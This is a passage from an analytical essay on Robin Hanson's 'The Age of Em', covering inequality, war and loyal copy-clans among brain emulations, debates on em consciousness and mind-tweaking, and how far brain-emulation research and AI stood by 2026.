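Someone one standard deviation above the median on a log scale has about 3.5 times the median fortune after 40 years and about 55 times after 400. Everyone in this example is equally skilled, so the whole gap comes from luck.

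The 400-year case is about the right comparison for Hanson's em era if fortunes rise and fall as fast as the economy grows. The era lasts only a year or two by the calendar, but if the economy doubles every month, two years contain 24 doublings, which would take our economy about 360 years.

Hanson based his own figure on the sizes of firms, cities and nations, which can last indefinitely and which, he observed in the talk, are more unequal than personal fortunes. He assumed that em fortunes would become similarly unequal. The richest person at the time had about $50 billion, or 0.02% of the world's wealth. Using "some simple stats", he projected that the richest person in the em world would have 3%, or 150 times that share. He pointed out that everyone else would still own the other 97%.

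Hanson doubts that ems would do much about inequality. In the post *Em Redistribution* he argues that people object strongly to only one kind, the difference in average individual income between families in the same nation. This kind is among the smallest. In the United States it is about a third of the inequality between siblings, which is much smaller than the inequality between people in different nations. Hanson suggests that people may object to it because it reminds them of the situations in which foragers shared food, or because it is the most profitable kind for political opportunists to exploit.

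If ems have the same instincts, they will compare average incomes between clans and find little difference, since nearly everyone earns close to subsistence. Clans would differ enormously in size, but nobody today redistributes money from families with many descendants to those with few.

The comparison between Hanson's clans and families is doubtful, because clans negotiate wages, own parts of firms and control votes. Governments act against firms that become too large, and a clan with a trillion members may seem to ems more like a monopoly than a family with many grandchildren.

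If any redistribution did happen and was based on individual income, it would take from humans and give to ems, because humans would be far richer than typical ems. Oddly, most of those ems would descend from the few humans whose clans had succeeded, so the descendants of unsuccessful humans would be paying them. A poor human who asked for help might have to become an em to get it, because ems cost less to support.

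### War

Hanson sees weak evidence that em cities would tax incomes more heavily if they often fought large, expensive wars. Over the last two centuries, big increases in top tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15% to 67% in 1917.

In the book, Hanson suggests that ems' poverty could make war more common, while their age could make it less common, since most are subjectively middle-aged or older. Because they live in a few very large cities, there should be fewer small wars and more big ones. Ems with backups needn't fear death in battle, but they would still fear the destruction war causes.

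The cities look like very good targets. Most of the population and its hardware are in a few dense places, and backups are useless without machines to run them on. Speed helps the defenders a little. A missile that takes half an hour to cross an ocean gives a kilo-em about three subjective weeks of warning, which is enough to send copies of many people elsewhere but not to move any buildings.

### Clans as superorganisms

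Shulman drew a more alarming conclusion from the same kind of copying. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

A superorganism keeps its copies from diverging by deleting each one after a short period of work and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved file. It can test that file exhaustively for loyalty beforehand. It can also try thousands of ways of training its members, keep the best results and delete the rest. At near-subsistence wages, even a modest gain in productivity would let such a group outbid ordinary ems for the hardware they need to live. Countries that allowed this practice might outcompete those that banned it.

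Shulman illustrates the danger with a nuclear-style standoff in which either side can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Individuals who care about themselves would find that terrible, but he wrote that for a superorganism it would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, since the winner could soon replace the lost members using the spoils of war.

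This example underestimates how much a superorganism would lose by going to war. An attacker that completely destroys the other side gets few spoils. Losing 90% of its hardware would also set it back by more than three doublings of the economy, or over three months at Hanson's growth rates. In that time, any rival that stayed out of the war would grow about tenfold. Even a group that doesn't fear death would therefore have a reason to avoid wars, and Hanson makes a similar point about destruction.

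Shulman's worry about control is harder to answer. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one loyal person, reset them before their opinions changed, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman thought this could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent dictatorship. Resetting could also help rival powers keep treaties, because joint teams of inspectors could go everywhere and be reset regularly so that they couldn't take military secrets home. In the milder version in Hanson's book, rulers become stronger partly because they can put their own spurs in positions of trust.

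The two accounts differ mainly in how long copies live. Marta's loyalty to her crew took years to form and ties her to 39 people from other clans. A war between the Martas and the Johns would divide every crew that had one of each, so ems have a strong reason to keep the peace. A soldier who exists for an hour has no crew and so lacks that reason. In Hanson's own scenario, short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work, so it already includes most of the conditions for Shulman's.

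In Hanson's version, clans are less able to act as superorganisms because spurs don't pass on what they learn. Skilled work needs ems who live long enough to gain experience, and those ems will make friends outside the clan. Guarding a door or watching a neighbour takes much less experience, so a clan would find it easiest to act as a superorganism in the army and the police.

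## Do the assumptions and the method stand up?

Marta, the invented logistics manager, would say that she is conscious, but this doesn't settle whether she is, because an emulation reproduces what its original would say.

### Is there anything it is like to be an em?

Chalmers thinks that an em like Marta could well be conscious. In his best-known argument, a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. Your behaviour never changes, so you go on saying that you can smell the coffee. If your consciousness disappeared during the operation, either it vanished all at once when a single neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or it faded while you sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it more plausible that you would stay conscious. An em has the same organisation as the fully replaced brain, so it should be conscious too.

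Pigliucci thinks consciousness is a biological process and compares it to photosynthesis. A computer can model every reaction in a leaf without making any sugar. Someone on Chalmers's side can answer that a simulated calculator really does add. The dispute is largely about whether experience is more like sugar or addition, and neither comparison settles that.

Agar tries to avoid the dispute with an argument he calls "Searle's Wager", after John Searle, the philosopher who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as a version of Pascal's wager. Suppose a scan would destroy your brain, and you think there is a 10% chance that Searle is right. The scan is then worthwhile only if life as an em would be at least a ninth better than the life you would otherwise have. A healthy forty-year-old might reasonably refuse, but someone with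 a month to live would lose little if Searle were right.

This only slightly weakens Hanson's forecast, because he needs only a few hundred volunteers. But it does affect who would volunteer, since the high earners he has in mind have the most to lose from the bet.

Most of Hanson's economics would hold even if ems behaved like people but felt nothing. Employers pay for work, so wages would still fall, cities would still fill with hardware, and firms would still prefer a Marta to a stranger. Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". In a shorter Econlib assessment (2016), he argued that a truly agnostic author would have spent about half the book on biological humans, instead of roughly 2%. This is a fair complaint about whose lives matter, but a less convincing one about forecasting, since anyone describing an economy with trillions of workers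 would write mostly about the workers, whether or not they felt anything.

Hanson's assessment of the em world depends more on ems being conscious. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, he advises readers who dislike this future to look at it first from its typical residents' point of view and see what they enjoy and take pride in. If ems aren't conscious, they have no point of view to take, and the question in the chapter's title has no interesting answer. The law might also depend on what people believe about em consciousness, as Caplan's argument about slavery assumes.

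### Would ems stay human?

Scott Alexander, the reviewer at Slate Star Codex, thinks Hanson's ems are far too human. Hanson assumes that nobody can redesign an em's mind, but Alexander's objection requires only crude changes.

Drugs already change how people think, though no one fully understands the brain. Hanson allows for "tweaks" of this kind and suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality to save time. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil does that now. An em has no heart or liver to damage, and an engineer could apply the simulated drug to only one region of the brain and reload a saved copy if the experiment went wrong.

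Alexander concentrates on two tweaks: a permanent simulated stimulant, which would keep workers' minds from wandering, and control of the brain's reward centre. An em who controlled its own reward centre could feel content at any time, so leisure would be pointless. If a boss had control instead, he could make the em want nothing except to finish the current task. Alexander considers this worse than slavery, and he notes that in Hanson's lightly regulated world only a few people would need to accept it, since firms could copy them.

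Ems seem unlikely to remain opaque for long. At $1 per hour of experience, as in the earlier wage example, a two-year trial on 1,000 copies would cost about $17.5 million. At a thousand times human speed, it would finish in under 18 hours. For ems to stay opaque, researchers would have to fail to redesign minds during what a kilo-em experiences as a millennium or more of research, on subjects that anyone can copy and restore. Hanson expects redesign to become possible eventually, but if that happens early, most of the society he describes never has time to develop.

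Still, a mind may be hard to improve even if it is easy to alter. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post written with help from Anthropic's model Claude, the LessWrong author djbinder points out that small chemical changes already have large effects. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory, and lost sleep disrupts learning. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far bigger intervention, with effects that are harder to predict. Hanson's answer to Caplan about docile workers also applies here, since a firm that needs initiative may lose more than it gains by suppressing it with drugs.

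That defence works well for engineers and managers but is much weaker for routine work. Alexander expects the process to go further and remove people's purposes from the economy altogether, and nothing in Hanson's economics rules this out. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Its owners become banks that exist only to grow, and its customers become other automated firms. Every step raises profits, and by the end nobody wants the batteries for anything outside the system. He sees little difference between that economy and one of fully tweaked ems, who would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay".

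### Can social theory forecast such a world?

Hanson says there is less than one chance in a thousand that his book is entirely accurate. This concedes very little, because ten independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, have only a one in 1,024 chance of all being true, and the book makes far more than ten.

In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, these figures suggest that he thought the assumptions had about a one in three chance of holding.

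Hanson cites Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* as evidence that forecasting is possible. Its predictions were 80% correct about computing and communications and 50% correct about other technology. Alexander objects that nearly all of Hanson's examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted simple quantities. The exception is John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 predicted what life would be like a century later. Alexander judged 8 of his 28 predictions at least somewhat correct, or 29%, close to Hanson's 30%. Watkins foresaw telephone calls to anywhere in the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples and thought English would lose the letters C, X and Q.

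Alexander traces the missing letters to an assumption that people will drop whatever is inefficient, and finds the same assumption in Hanson's book. Hanson often predicts that competition will lead ems to adopt the best institutions, including prediction markets, which he has promoted for decades with mixed results. The assumption is safer for wages than for institutions. Wages fall as long as each firm copies workers who make it money, which no firm needs permission to do, but adopting a better voting system requires agreement from people who may be doing well under the old one.

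Many of Hanson's smaller forecasts also depend on ems having ordinary human brains. For example, he says mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. People therefore need a break every hour or two, so he expects many em tasks, and many spurs, to last about an hour. This reasoning is sensible unless spurs are given the stimulants Alexander mentions.

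*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to the historical argument, which projects the next growth era from earlier ones, on the grounds that science advances by finding mechanisms, not just by assuming that the future will resemble the past. Hanson does give a mechanism for fast growth, which is that factories could make workers, but it doesn't explain why there should be one more distinct era. His case for that rests mostly on the pattern of past eras.

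*Intelligence Unbound* also contains a chapter by Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on how well people have predicted AI. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it covers both successes and failures. The chapter is more relevant to Hanson's dates, which have been his least successful predictions, than to his economics.

### Would ems come first?

Hanson based his view of AI on an informal survey. He asked researchers with at least twenty years in the field what share of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries, whereas he thought emulation would take roughly one century.

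Alexander attacked this comparison in 2016. Hanson had set aside published surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years, and he hadn't asked neuroscientists the same question about emulation. Hanson's evidence that extra funding would do little to speed up AI came from a study of crop research. Alexander also pointed out that engineers usually succeed without copying biology. For example, the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings, and power plants don't digest food.

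Ten years later, Hanson's estimate for emulation still looks reasonable, but his estimate for AI doesn't. His book's scenario depends on other AI being less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That score doesn't show that AI is less than halfway there, because the index doesn't measure distance from human ability. The score also rose by almost 39 percentage points in about a year, and ems are probably decades away.

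Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They count a model as an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on your diary might imitate your style, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if you asked about one that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't.

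Mapping the brain's wiring has advanced the most. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain presented a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

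A wiring map is also far from a working mind. Hobbyists soon posted videos in which the fly's brain appeared to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take or how each neuron behaves electrically. The Beat Saber program's maker said it had been overtrained on one track, and it made little use of what the fly saw.

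A more serious attempt has similar gaps. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons connected to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. But separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move its legs, and its vision barely affects what it does. The model also largely lacks learning and hormonal changes.

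The lack of learning matters a great deal for Hanson's scenario, in which a firm trains one worker and copies the result. djbinder thinks an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, too short even for an hour-long spur. Researchers also need recordings from living brains to set a model's parameters, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded every electrical pulse from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

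Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects a good emulation of a fly or young zebrafish in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He allows that it could take a further 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, also puts it a few decades away. These dates are compatible with Hanson's timeframe of a century and with Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* is more cautious, calling a full synapse-level map of a human brain "far beyond technical and economic feasibility" at present.

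Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic emulation would be a scientific triumph but of little use to the employers in Hanson's scenario, who want copies of a particular gifted lawyer with her memories and skills. Copying a specific person is a further step, and Schons gives no date for it.

AI could speed up this work, but that wouldn't make ems arrive before human-level AI. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process, since much of it involves handling brain tissue. In djbinder's estimate, even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least six months under very optimistic assumptions, and more likely over a year.

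The first ems would also be expensive. djbinder estimates that running one would take about 20,000 high-end AI chips, at around $40,000 an hour. That price would have to halve about 15 times to reach the $1 an hour in the wage example. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model.

Speed is also a problem. With current connections between chips, djbinder thinks an em might reach five times human speed. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must finish one step before starting the next. For a kilo-em, each step would have to take a ten-millionth of a second, during which light travels only 30 metres. Better hardware could be much more compact. Distant parts of the brain may also not need to synchronise at every step, because real signals take milliseconds to cross a brain. Kilo-ems may therefore be possible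 eventually, but they would need machines very different from today's data centres.

Emulations could still arrive before human-level AI, as Hanson assumes, if governments stopped AI development and allowed emulation to continue. djbinder thinks a global moratorium on AI would most favor investing in ems, but gives only about a 1% chance that the world agrees on one and also finds ems useful.

Hanson has continued to speak on the subject. In 2025 he discussed large language models in Closer To Truth's *Robin Hanson on the Age of AI and Large Language Models*, and in 2026 he gave a talk under the book's title at Vision Weekend in Puerto Rico. In another talk on the book, he said emulation was plausible enough to be worth considering but not obviously going to happen.

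He also said there that several of his conclusions, including the fall in wages, apply to "any sort of robot". In another chapter of *Intelligence Unbound*, Michael Anissimov came closer to describing the AI of 2026. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he imagined AIs that sell their labour over the internet and spend the proceeds on better software and hardware.

If AI comes first, ems may still exist, but probably for different reasons than Hanson gives. djbinder argues that their value would have to come from something that requires a human, such as a particular person's identity or values. People might then make an em because they love or trust the original person, and the em wouldn't have to outwork rivals to pay for hardware. Hanson's arguments about subsistence wages, farmer-like values and a few hundred dominant clans all depend on that competition.
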